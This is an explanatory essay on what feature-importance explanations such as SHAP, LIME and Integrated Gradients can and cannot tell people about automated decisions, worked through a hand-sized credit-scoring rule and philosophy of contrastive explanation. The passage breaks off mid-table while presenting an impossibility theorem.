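# What feature-importance explanations can and cannot tell people about automated decisions

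## A refused application and the questions it raises

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes by applying a rule to data about a person. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such programs to sort applicants, who often want to know why they got the result they did. A common answer lists the inputs that counted most, each with a score. Another states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The field that produces such answers is called explainable AI (XAI), and Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe its common goal as making AI understandable by people. Whether an answer helps depends first on what the person wanted to know, and the questions people ask about a decision differ more than their wording suggests.

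### A credit model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their monthly income and how many credit accounts they hold. An applicant gets 10 points for every €1,000 of monthly income. She also gets 30 points for holding exactly three accounts, or 10 fewer for each account above or below three. The lender adds the two scores and approves anyone who reaches 55.

score = 10 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + 30 − 10 × |accounts − 3|

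Ana earns €3,000 a month and holds five accounts. She gets 30 points for income and 10 for accounts, 40 in all. Ben earns the same but holds only one account, and he gets the same points as Ana in each category. The lender refuses them both.

A rule like this, which turns facts about a case into a result, is called a model, and its inputs (here income and number of accounts) are called features. Most of the models that worry people come from machine learning, where a program fits the rule to past cases, such as earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Such a model may have hundreds of features and no formula that a person could read. The invented rule fits on one line, so anyone can compare an explanation with it and see what the explanation leaves out.

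To explain Ana's refusal, the lender only has to show how she got 40 points and that approval requires 55. Explaining the model would require stating the rule for all applicants, including one with €6,000 a month and no accounts, who would get 60 points and be approved. Ana's calculation alone is not enough to work out the result for that applicant or for Ben.

It is harder to explain a complex model, both as a whole and for a single result. Liao and Varshney describe a common way to give an overview of the whole model, in which developers train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the complex one and then show people the simpler model. For a single result, many methods give each feature an importance score, a number representing its contribution to that prediction. Liao and Varshney separately discuss methods for finding out how the model would respond to a different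 input.

### What a refused person may ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) present the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that users might ask an AI system. They started with existing explanation methods, worked out which question each could answer, and added questions that came up in interviews. The table puts each of the bank's nine categories into Ana's words and, where possible, answers it from the lender's rule.

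| Category | Ana's question | What the lender could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | You scored 40: 30 for income and 10 for accounts. Approval takes 55. |
| Why not | Why did you not approve me, as I expected? | That depends on what made you expect it. |
| What if | What if I closed one account? | You would score 50, and we would still refuse you. |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Three accounts; or an income of €4,500; or four accounts and €3,500. |
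| How to still be this | What could change and leave the result as it is? | With five accounts, any income below €4,500. |
| How | How do you score people in general? | The whole rule. |
| Data | Whose records did you build this on? | The rule does not contain the answer. |
| Performance | How often do you refuse people who would have repaid? | The rule does not contain the answer. |
| Output | What else do you use my score for? | The rule does not contain the answer. |

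Applicants can be harmed when the reason for a refusal is confused with advice on how to be approved. Suppose the lender correctly writes to Ana that she has too many credit accounts. She closes one, applies again, scores 50 and is refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for denied requests, describes a similar case. An applicant for benefits who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again, losing time and money. The study recommends naming every reason or saying that more than one applies. Ana would also need to know how large a change is required.

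Liao and colleagues showed the question bank to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all working on different AI products, and asked which of the questions their users raised. Questions about a single prediction came up for every product and often ranked at the top. The designers said that users mostly ask *why* when a result surprises them, which means they had expected a different one. Several designers said that they could get an answer to *why* from the available tools but not to *why not*. One of them worked on a sales tool and used LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near one case and reports the simple model's weights. LIME would give the boot cut as the reason an item was not going to sell, but she wanted to know "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

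Only three of the 170 user questions the researchers collected in the same interviews were *what if* or *how to be that* questions, and the designers did not rank them high. This is weak evidence about Ana's case, because she is the subject of the prediction. The users of IBM's products were people such as doctors and supply-chain managers, who consult a prediction about a patient or a shipment. Liao and Varshney list affected people as a separate group, who aim to contest the decision or seek recourse, meaning a course of action that leads to a better decision. The 2020 evidence is also second-hand, as the researchers point out, because it consists of what designers at one company said about their users.

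Later studies worked directly with users. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while they searched for pictures with an AI tool, without prompting them to ask for explanations. From their remarks, the researchers identified 11 questions missing from the question bank. One of these, who is responsible for the system, came up often. The researchers also had trouble applying the question bank because the same remarks often fit both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

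*Information That Matters* (2024) is closer to Ana's situation. It reports interviews with 24 people who had little or no experience of AI, recruited at an Austrian employment agency and at an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each heard about one of two systems, a fall-detecting wristband or a model for predicting job-seekers' chances of work, and had to vote on whether to adopt it. They could question the interviewer freely for 15 minutes before they saw a shortened version of the question bank, so the researchers could separate the questions people asked unprompted from those they asked after seeing the list. The researchers also sorted the questions by whether the person wanted to know technical details, what some part of the system does, or the purposes of the people behind it.

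Prompting matters because users who are asked whether they would like a certain explanation tend to say yes, even if they don't need it. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) attributes this finding to Droste and colleagues. Deters and colleagues avoided the problem by making explanations available throughout a program and counting which ones people opened. That gives better evidence, but someone has to write all the explanations first. None of the interviews at IBM, in the picture search or in Austria recorded the questions of people whom a system had just turned down. The question bank is therefore best read as a list of what Ana might ask, and we can still only guess how often people in her position ask each question.

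### Why this rather than that

The designers' remark about surprise has a counterpart in philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton notes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, yet normally only the spark explains it. The explanation also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may attribute a famine to drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not stocking enough food. Lipton argues that they have different questions in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it came to India rather than to other countries.

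A why question of this kind has the form "why P rather than Q?". Anyone who asks it assumes that P, the fact, happened and that Q, the foil, did not. Ana therefore cannot sensibly ask why the lender refused her rather than Ben, because it refused Ben too. The fact and the foil need not exclude each other. We can ask why a famine struck India rather than another country, even though both could have had one. On what Lipton calls the difference model, we answer by citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

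Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this account to AI researchers (this is not the Miller who worked on the question bank). In his example, Elizabeth opens a door. One may ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael doing so. He also distinguishes two terms that people tend to confuse. The foil is the outcome that the asker expected, and a counterfactual is the imagined case in which the cause was absent.

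Three of Ana's acquaintances each scored 60 points and got the loan. Carla earns €3,000, like Ana, but holds three accounts. Dan holds five accounts, like Ana, but earns €5,000. Eva earns €4,000 and holds four accounts.

- Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than Carla? Because Ana has two accounts more than Carla. Income cannot be the answer, since they earn the same.
- Why did it refuse Ana rather than Dan? Because she earns €2,000 less. Her accounts explain nothing here, because Dan has just as many.
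- Why did it refuse Ana rather than Eva? With Eva's income and her own accounts Ana would score 50. With Eva's accounts and her own income she would score 50 again. It takes both differences to explain the contrast.

Ana's file is the same in every comparison, but "You have too many accounts" fully answers her question when she is thinking of Carla and doesn't answer it at all when she is thinking of Dan. Eva's case is also difficult for the theory. Lipton admits that real contrasts seldom involve only one difference, and he leaves open what an explanation should include when there are several.

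Dan's case also tests a rival definition from David Lewis, who proposed that to explain P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Ana's five accounts helped to cause her refusal, but they would have had no part in a refusal of Dan, because his own accounts would have counted instead. Her accounts therefore meet Lewis's condition, yet they don't explain why the lender refused Ana and not Dan. Lipton makes this objection with two patients who both had syphilis, only one of whom developed paresis, a late complication.

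Ana might have nobody else in mind and ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Lipton argues that such questions are vague because they call for a judgement about what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and there are usually many possibilities. If the lender had approved Ana, she might have had three accounts, or €4,500 a month, or four accounts and €3,500 a month, and nothing in her question determines which. If she compares herself with Carla instead, the comparison holds fixed whatever the two women have in common, including things Ana does not know they share, and only one possibility remains.

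Lipton thinks this is a large part of why people use foils, and he gives a practical case. His car is belching black smoke, and a god gives him a complete set of causes and laws from which the smoke follows. This may be of little use to him, because many of the causes in the set also cause the engine to run, and removing one of those would stop the engine along with the smoke. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to point to the part that needs repair.

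### What counts as a cause

All of this depends on what "cause" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the philosopher James Woodward's test roughly as follows: C causes E if and only if there is a possible intervention on C under which E, or the probability of its various values, would change. Like a clean experiment, an intervention changes C and affects E, if at all, only through C.

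The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Air pressure moves the dial and also brings on storms, so the dial and storms go together. If an experimenter sets the dial at random, they no longer go together, which shows that the dial does not cause storms. The entry also describes a flawed experiment in which patients take a useless drug and get better because of a placebo effect. Giving them the drug led to their recovery, but not through the drug's own action.

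The lender's rule makes the test easy to run, since one can alter one entry in Ana's file and leave the other alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do*(X = x) for setting X to a value, as against merely observing that it has that value. The effect on Ana's score of setting her accounts to three instead of five, with income at €3,000, is then

score under *do*(accounts = 3) − score under *do*(accounts = 5) = 60 − 40 = 20.

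Those 20 points take her past 55, so the number of accounts is a cause of her refusal. Her income is also a cause, because a rise to €4,500 would change the decision. A rise to €4,000 would not, since it would leave her at 50, but the test requires only that some change would alter the result. Her shoe size is not a cause because the rule does not use it.

Whether a feature is a cause of a decision depends on the applicant's other circumstances. Someone with five accounts who earns €2,000 scores 30. Changing his number of accounts to three adds the same 20 points, which brings him to 50, and he is still refused. No other number of accounts would give him a higher score. For him, the number of accounts is a cause of the score but not of the refusal. The encyclopedia accordingly defines the effect of a change relative to background circumstances, and anyone who calls a feature a cause of a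 decision should be able to say which applicants this is true for.

Woodward holds that an explanation of why something happened must show how the result would have varied with the factors it cites. He calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The requirement rules out some explanations that are true and seem relevant. The standard example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

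Critics have complained that the account is circular, because intervening on something means causing it to change. According to the encyclopedia, Woodward has indeed not reduced causation to anything simpler, but an experimenter testing whether C causes E needs causal knowledge about the intervention, not about the link between C and E. That seems enough for the present purpose, because someone can change a five to a three and observe the result without first reducing causation to something simpler.

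### Does every why question have a foil?

Lipton wrote that many why questions are contrastive. Miller's survey goes further, claiming that explanations always answer a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", even when the asker leaves Q unspoken. *Explainable AI* (2017) says most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists in the area think all why questions are contrastive, but philosophers, at least, disagree about this more than it suggests. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts the claim and thinks older theories of explanation could handle contrasts anyway. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, names four more philosophers who try to analyse contrastive explanations in terms of ordinary ones.

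The case for the strong claim rests on examples like that of the bank robber Willy Sutton. A priest asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton said it was because the money was there. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The argument is that the question has no definite meaning without a foil.

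Paul Humphreys and Peter Markwick object that a person can ask a why question with no contrast in mind. When a sample of copper burns with a green flame, someone may want to know why there is a green flame without wondering why it is green rather than red, or why there is a flame rather than none. A defender of the strong claim can insist that she must at least mean "rather than there not being a green flame". But a real foil narrows the question, as Carla did for Ana, and "P rather than not P" does not. Ruben calls it "a tedious pleonasm", and Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, agrees that the move is ad hoc.

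Gijsbers concedes that such questions exist and asks what would answer them. Someone who rejects every particular contrast must want to know everything that made a difference to there being a green flame, and nobody can tell her that. He borrows the example of a man who sees a colleague fall past his third-floor window. Somebody tells the man that the colleague was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, and cites the law of gravity. These facts are sufficient for the event, but the man is about as puzzled as before, because he wanted to know why his colleague was not safely inside. Any explanation people actually give therefore covers some contrasts and leaves out others. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a complete one that nobody ever has, and that the two camps are arguing about whether the fragments or the whole should be called an "explanation".

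Shan doubts that the distinction is worth keeping, because on those terms one side of it is empty. That may be right as philosophy. The universal claim is too strong as a description of what askers have in mind, but the objection doesn't affect the weaker point that every answer is partial, which is the point that matters for Ana. The lender's rule is so short that the lender could give her every contrast it settles. She would still have to ask the people who chose the rule why the line falls at 55 rather than 40, or why a fifth account should count against anybody. If she only asks "why did you refuse me?", whoever writes the reply decides which contrasts it covers, and she may not notice that there were others.

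A how question is about the process that turns a system's inputs into outputs. It needs no foil, and its answer describes the system's parts and steps, whereas the answer to a why question cites a difference.

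## What a feature-importance score measures

Suppose the lender sends Ana two importance scores, −10 for income and −15 for accounts. They add up to −25, yet Ana missed approval by only 15 points. The 25 is the difference between her 40 points and 65, the average for a group of other applicants. Researchers call such a group the reference group, or baseline. The scores therefore compare Ana's result with a foil, here the group's average, and a reader who doesn't know the foil can't interpret them.

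### Sharing out the gap

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, the amount each one adds to the earnings may depend on who is already there. Each member's share, called her Shapley value, is the average amount she adds across all possible orders of arrival.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed explaining predictions this way in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper about a software package of that name. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then introduced the version called SHAP, in which features take the place of team members and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

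φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ_R [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

- R is one order in which the features could arrive. There are n! orders (two for two features, six for three), and Σ_R means that we add up the bracket over all of them.
- P is the set of features that come before i in that order, and P ∪ {i} is the same set with i added.
- v(P) is the model's average output when the features in P have the applicant's own values and the reference group supplies the others. If P is empty, this is the plain reference average.

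The bracket is the change in the average output when feature i arrives, and dividing by n! turns the sum into an average.

The four members of Ana's reference group earn €3,000, €4,000, €4,000 and €5,000 and hold two, three, three and four accounts respectively, which gives them 50, 70, 70 and 70 points, or 65 on average. If all four had Ana's income but kept their own accounts, their points would be 50, 60, 60 and 50, and the average would fall to 55, so income contributes −10. If they also had her five accounts, each would have 40 points, so accounts contribute −15. In the other order, her accounts take the average from 65 to 50 and her income takes it from 50 to 40. The contributions are the same in both orders because the lender's rule assigns points for income and accounts separately, then adds them. When one feature's effect depends on another, the contributions can depend on the order,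 which is why the formula averages over the orders.

The scores always add up to the gap:

prediction = reference average + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

For Ana, this is 40 = 65 − 10 − 15. Ben gets the same two scores, although he holds fewer accounts than Ana, who holds the most in the group.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among features meets three conditions: the scores add up as above, a feature missing from the case gets a score of zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. People often cite this theorem in favour of SHAP, but it applies only after someone has chosen v. Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019) compared several methods that are all justified by the uniqueness of Shapley values, and found that they gave the same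 input very different scores, even without any approximation.

Approximating the scores adds further uncertainty. The number of possible sets P doubles with each new feature, so twenty features make more than a million. Most software therefore estimates the scores from samples. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing it with 100 randomly chosen other hours. The time of day got a score of −10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so they could not tell whether the score was positive or negative. When they used all their test data, the interval shrank to between 0 and 5.1.

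### Other reference groups, other scores

Suppose the lender compares Ana with four applicants who have the same incomes as before but hold five accounts each. They average 50 points. The rule and Ana's file haven't changed, and her income score is still −10. But her accounts score is now 0, because everyone in the group gets 10 points for accounts, as she does. Ben's accounts score is also 0, even though he holds one account and they hold five.

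| Ana compared with | Average points | Income score | Accounts score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four applicants | 65 | −10 | −15 |
| Four applicants who all hold five accounts | 50 | −10 | 0 |
| The three of the original four who were approved | 70 | −13.3 | −16.7 |
| Carla alone | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| Dan alone | 60 | −20 | 0 |

When Carla or Dan is the only reference, the scores match the answers to "why Ana rather than Carla?" and "why Ana rather than Dan?". Merrick and Taly proved that a score against a group, computed as above, equals the average of the scores against each member alone. Against the original four, Ana's accounts score −10, −20, −20 and −10, for an average of −15.

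Such an average can hide large scores that cancel out. Eva earns €4,000, so her income scores +10 against the poorest of the four, −10 against the richest and 0 against the other two. Her income score is the average of these, 0, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in the bicycle forecast. The time of day had a tiny average score, but it had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

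They also compared two reference groups for a loan decision. Using data from Lending Club, an online lender, they trained a model to predict default and picked a high-income borrower whom it would reject. The model put this borrower's risk of default at 0.28. When the reference group was all applicants, whose predicted risk averaged 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. When the reference group was only accepted applicants, whose predicted risk averaged 0.05, recent accounts scored 0.11, income and credit score 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set of scores would think that income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio had nothing to do with the rejection.

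### Who asks about the average?

SHAP scores do answer one why question, namely why Ana got this score rather than the reference average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the scores this way and doubt that the average is a sensible comparison. There may be no case with the average output, and then it is unlikely to be what anyone expected. The average in Ana's reference group is 65 points, but nobody in the group has that score. Ana wouldn't know the average unless the lender told her, and she was hoping to reach 55.

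Some people want the comparison with the average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, say it is particularly interesting for understanding outliers. An analyst who wonders why one payment among thousands has such a high fraud score is asking for nearly that comparison, though a rejected applicant usually isn't.

Merrick and Taly suggest choosing the reference group to fit the question. If a program gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays. Likewise, they would compare a rejected applicant with accepted ones. This brings the scores closer to what Ana wants to know, but the three approved applicants average 70 points, so the scores now divide up a gap of 30, twice the number of points she was short. Kumar and colleagues also question the averaging. Each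 bracket in the formula is a separate contrast, and they see no clear reason why the average of all of them should be a good summary, since people who explain things to one another pick out the contrasts that matter.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how users respond to such comparisons. In the study, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using eight versions of Shapley scores. One version drew its reference cases only from those with a particular model output, much as Merrick and Taly recommend. The odds of a participant calling it clear were about a third lower than average. However, the participants were judging other people's cases, and the screen had the same layout for every version. An applicant might find the comparison clearer if someone explained it to her.

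### Slopes and paths

LIME scores have a different meaning from SHAP scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed the method to work with any model. A program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results. Usually g is just a weighted sum of a few features. The program looks for the g that makes

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

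as small as possible. Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the complex model's output for it, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original case. The scores are the weights in g.

Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, interpret a LIME weight as the change in the output when the feature increases by one unit and the other features stay constant. Suppose the altered copies of Ana's file have four, five or six accounts, which earn 20, 10 and 0 points. Her weight is then −10 per account. Copies of Ben's file with none, one or two accounts earn 0, 10 and 20 points, so his weight is +10. The two applicants have identical SHAP scores but opposite LIME weights, because a SHAP score is a share of a gap and a LIME weight is a slope.

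Carla holds three accounts and would lose points with more or fewer. The best straight line through 20, 30 and 20 is flat, so LIME gives her number of accounts a weight of 0, although it matters a great deal at that point. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits and showing the user the result.

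LIME weights need not add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. LIME uses a function, π, to set how much each sample counts when it fits the weights. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a particular formula replaces Ribeiro and colleagues' choice of π, the weights are Shapley values and do add up to that difference. Their KernelSHAP program calculates SHAP scores this way.

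Integrated Gradients was designed for neural networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it with a single reference case x′, such as an all-black image, and a straight path from there to the actual input x. At each point on the path, one measures how steeply the output F rises with feature i. The score adds up these slopes and multiplies the result by the distance the feature has travelled:

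scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the reference case to the actual one. These scores also add up to a difference in output, F(x) − F(x′), but all the features change together, so there is no need to consider the orders in which features could be added.

The scores also depend on the reference case, so the same input can have two different sets of scores, each correct for its own reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, with an input where both equal 1. If the reference case is (0, 0), each feature scores ½. If it is (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1.

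### What replaces an absent feature

To calculate v, a program has to fill in values for the features that have not yet been added. For Ana, we took these values from the whole reference group, regardless of what we already knew about her. Researchers call this the interventional or marginal treatment. The conditional treatment takes them only from people who share the applicant's known values.

Fay, the first member of the reference group, earns €3,000 and holds two accounts. She has 50 points, 15 below the average. The interventional treatment gives her −10 for income and −5 for accounts. The conditional treatment gives her −7.5 for each. Nobody else in the group earns €3,000 or holds two accounts, so once we know either fact, only Fay matches and the average is 50. The feature considered first therefore gets the full −15 and the other gets 0, and each feature's score is its average over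 the two possible orders.

The conditional calculation fails for Ana because nobody in the group holds five accounts. A program would have to estimate what people with five accounts are like. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) concludes that conditional scores are highly sensitive to such sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional treatment. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional treatment in the first place. They distinguish the facts about a person from the values entered into the program. Income and number of accounts may be correlated among real people, but entering a different income doesn't change the accounts field. To learn what the program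 does with an input, we should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they do in the whole group. This is Pearl's *do* operation again, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

One example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second. The two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. The conditional treatment gives each feature a score of ¼, even the one the model ignores, while the interventional treatment gives ½ to the first feature and 0 to the second.

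This kind of mistake could matter a lot. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose hiring program recommends every man and no woman. All the good lifters among the applicants are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting, as though the program gave both equal weight. The interventional scores are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests in which the interventional scores came closer to the correct answer. They used weighted sums and defined the correct answer as each feature's weight times its distance from the average. The interventional definition gives this same result for any weighted sum, so the tests add little to the argument.

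The main objection to the interventional treatment is that it creates combinations of features that no real person could have. Suppose the lender also recorded how many accounts each applicant had opened this year. The program might then combine Ben's single account with another applicant's three new ones. A model trained on real applicants has seen no such case, so its output may be arbitrary, but that output still enters Ben's scores. *shapr* argues for conditional values largely for this reason. Kumar and colleagues add that a dishonest developer can exploit the weakness. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated against real people but not on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

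Kumar and colleagues find a different fault in the conditional treatment. Say the lender's database has a second column that merely repeats the number of accounts. Any one of Fay's three features is now enough to identify her. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores −5. Her income score has gone from −7.5 to −5, though the rule still gives every applicant the same points as before. Write Δ for the change when income arrives. In general, her income score is

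without the copy: ½ Δ(nothing known) + ½ Δ(accounts known)

with the copy: ⅓ Δ(nothing known) + ⅔ Δ(accounts known)

When the copy is included, income is more often added after the information about accounts. Its score stays the same only if it contributes equally whether or not that information is already there. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of one model, where a sensitive feature has an exact stand-in among the other columns. The auditors would get different scores if one counted the stand-in as a feature and the other didn't.

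Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two treatments a catch-22. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each is right for some purpose. A refused borrower wants to know about the bank's particular model, so Chen and colleagues recommend interventional scores, which give credit only to features the model uses. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's action doesn't care about one particular model. In the paper's experiment, 40 genes out of 1,000 determined a simulated drug response, and conditional scores found more of the 40 than interventional scores did, because they spread credit over genes that vary together.

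That seems a good answer in Ana's case, since the lender refused her by applying its rule. But *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that interventional scores ignore any causal links between the features in the real world.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the interventional version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP tools default to the interventional version. A list of scores labelled "SHAP" could therefore be either kind. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the version affected how clear participants found the scores and how confident they felt, but none of the eight versions reliably made their decisions more accurate.

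### What the scores are good for

Defenders of importance scores recommend them for dividing up a prediction consistently, which is useful to someone who knows the reference group. They also recommend the scores for finding faults in models, where the evidence is more concrete. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages it had not seen, so its fault was not apparent from its accuracy. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism class.

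In one case, patients' ID numbers predicted their diagnosis in the training data, an accident that would not recur in use. A patient ID near the top of a list of scores would alert any doctor to the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar use for conditional scores. They trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, which still got a conditional score because it varies with other features such as waist size. In the same way, a lender could check whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive trait that the developers left out. In all of these cases, the score gives an expert a reason to investigate. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley scores might help in that way, but doubt that the scores directly answer any specific question about errors or bias.

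It is less clear how far to trust a score that points at an odd feature. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a study from the finance company Credit Karma, notes that developers usually choose among SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME by convention. Katakam tested all three on invented data in which most of the 20 features were pure noise. Depending on the task, the noise features received 16% to 50% of the total score from SHAP, 25% to 53% from Integrated Gradients and 17% to 63% from LIME. These figures may make the methods look worse than they are, because the networks had learned their training data perfectly, including partly random labels, and so may have been using some of the noise.

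Different methods can also give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same ranking of features. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method makes assumptions, and they trace the differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the case is compared with, which path leads from one to the other, which altered copies count as nearby, and, for methods that pass scores back through a neural network, what quantity must be preserved on the way. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions alongside published scores. For Ana's list, that would mean adding at least that these are interventional SHAP scores and that they compare her with four applicants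 who average 65 points.

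## Why a score does not tell what a change would do

If Ana takes her accounts score of −15 as a reason to open a sixth account, her result drops from 40 points to 30. She needs fewer accounts, while Ben, who has only one, needs more. Ben also has 40 points and the same two scores as Ana, so the lender could send them identical lists. Nobody could tell from such a list which of them should close accounts and which should open them.

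Both lists also contain −10 for income. Interpreting that number the same way leads to good advice, because every extra €1,000 adds 10 points whatever an applicant earns. But applicants can't tell from the list that income is the feature for which this interpretation works.

Someone who knows the reference group can do better. Its members hold three accounts on average. Ana is above that and Ben is below it, and both have negative scores, so each might conclude that moving towards the average would help. They would be right. The matching advice for a positive score is to move further away from the average, and Kumar and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. A model has a single feature, x, which follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its output is

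f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, so her score is +2. An output of 2 is the highest the model can give, and hers would fall if she raised or lowered x. At x = 2, for example, she would get 1. She might still expect a higher x to help, because her x is above average and her score is positive. But her score only measures how far her output is from the average, and she wants to know how her output would change if her x were slightly different.

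Using reference cases with a desirable result, as Merrick and Taly suggest, helps only partly. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input to its reference value is just one of the contributions that go into the average. Suppose the model from the previous section, which multiplies two features, has an input where both equal 1 and a reference case where both equal 0. Each feature scores ½, but changing either one to 0 would lower the output by 1.

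When a model multiplies features, their scores can also fail to show which one is worth changing. Kumar and colleagues show that if the features are independent and each averages 0, they all get the same score, whatever their values. For example, if a model multiplies two such features with values of 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5. Adding 1 to the larger feature raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the smaller raises it to 20.

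A different reference group can reverse the sign of a score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model g = x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. If other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their squares average 13, and her score for x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If the values are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the squares average 28, and her score is 28 − 16 = +12. In both cases, the slope at her position is −8, so lowering x₂ a little would raise g. Likewise, if Ana were compared with applicants who all hold six accounts, her score for accounts would be +10, but she would still need fewer.

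### Two rules behind one list

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about one person under two different rules, whereas Ana and Ben are two people under the same rule. Knowing everything in the person's file would resolve the problem in Ana and Ben's case, but the theorem applies even when the reader knows all of it.

The theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

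- A method is complete if the scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference average, as Ana's add up to −25.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Ana's accounts score would still be −15 if the lender changed how it counts income.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For a model that adds up separate functions, they fix the score of feature j completely:

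φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference group

Here fⱼ is the part of the model that handles feature j, and xⱼ is the applicant's value for that feature. Ana's five accounts earn 10 points and the group's accounts earn 25 on average, so her score is 10 − 25 = −15. That average depends on how the model treats the group's members, who may be quite unlike her. Someone could therefore change the rule for them and for applicants very similar to Ana without changing her score, as long as the average stays at 25.

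The table shows the points for accounts under the lender's rule and under an invented rival. Income counts the same in both.

| Number of accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points under the lender's rule | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Points under the rival rule | 20 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

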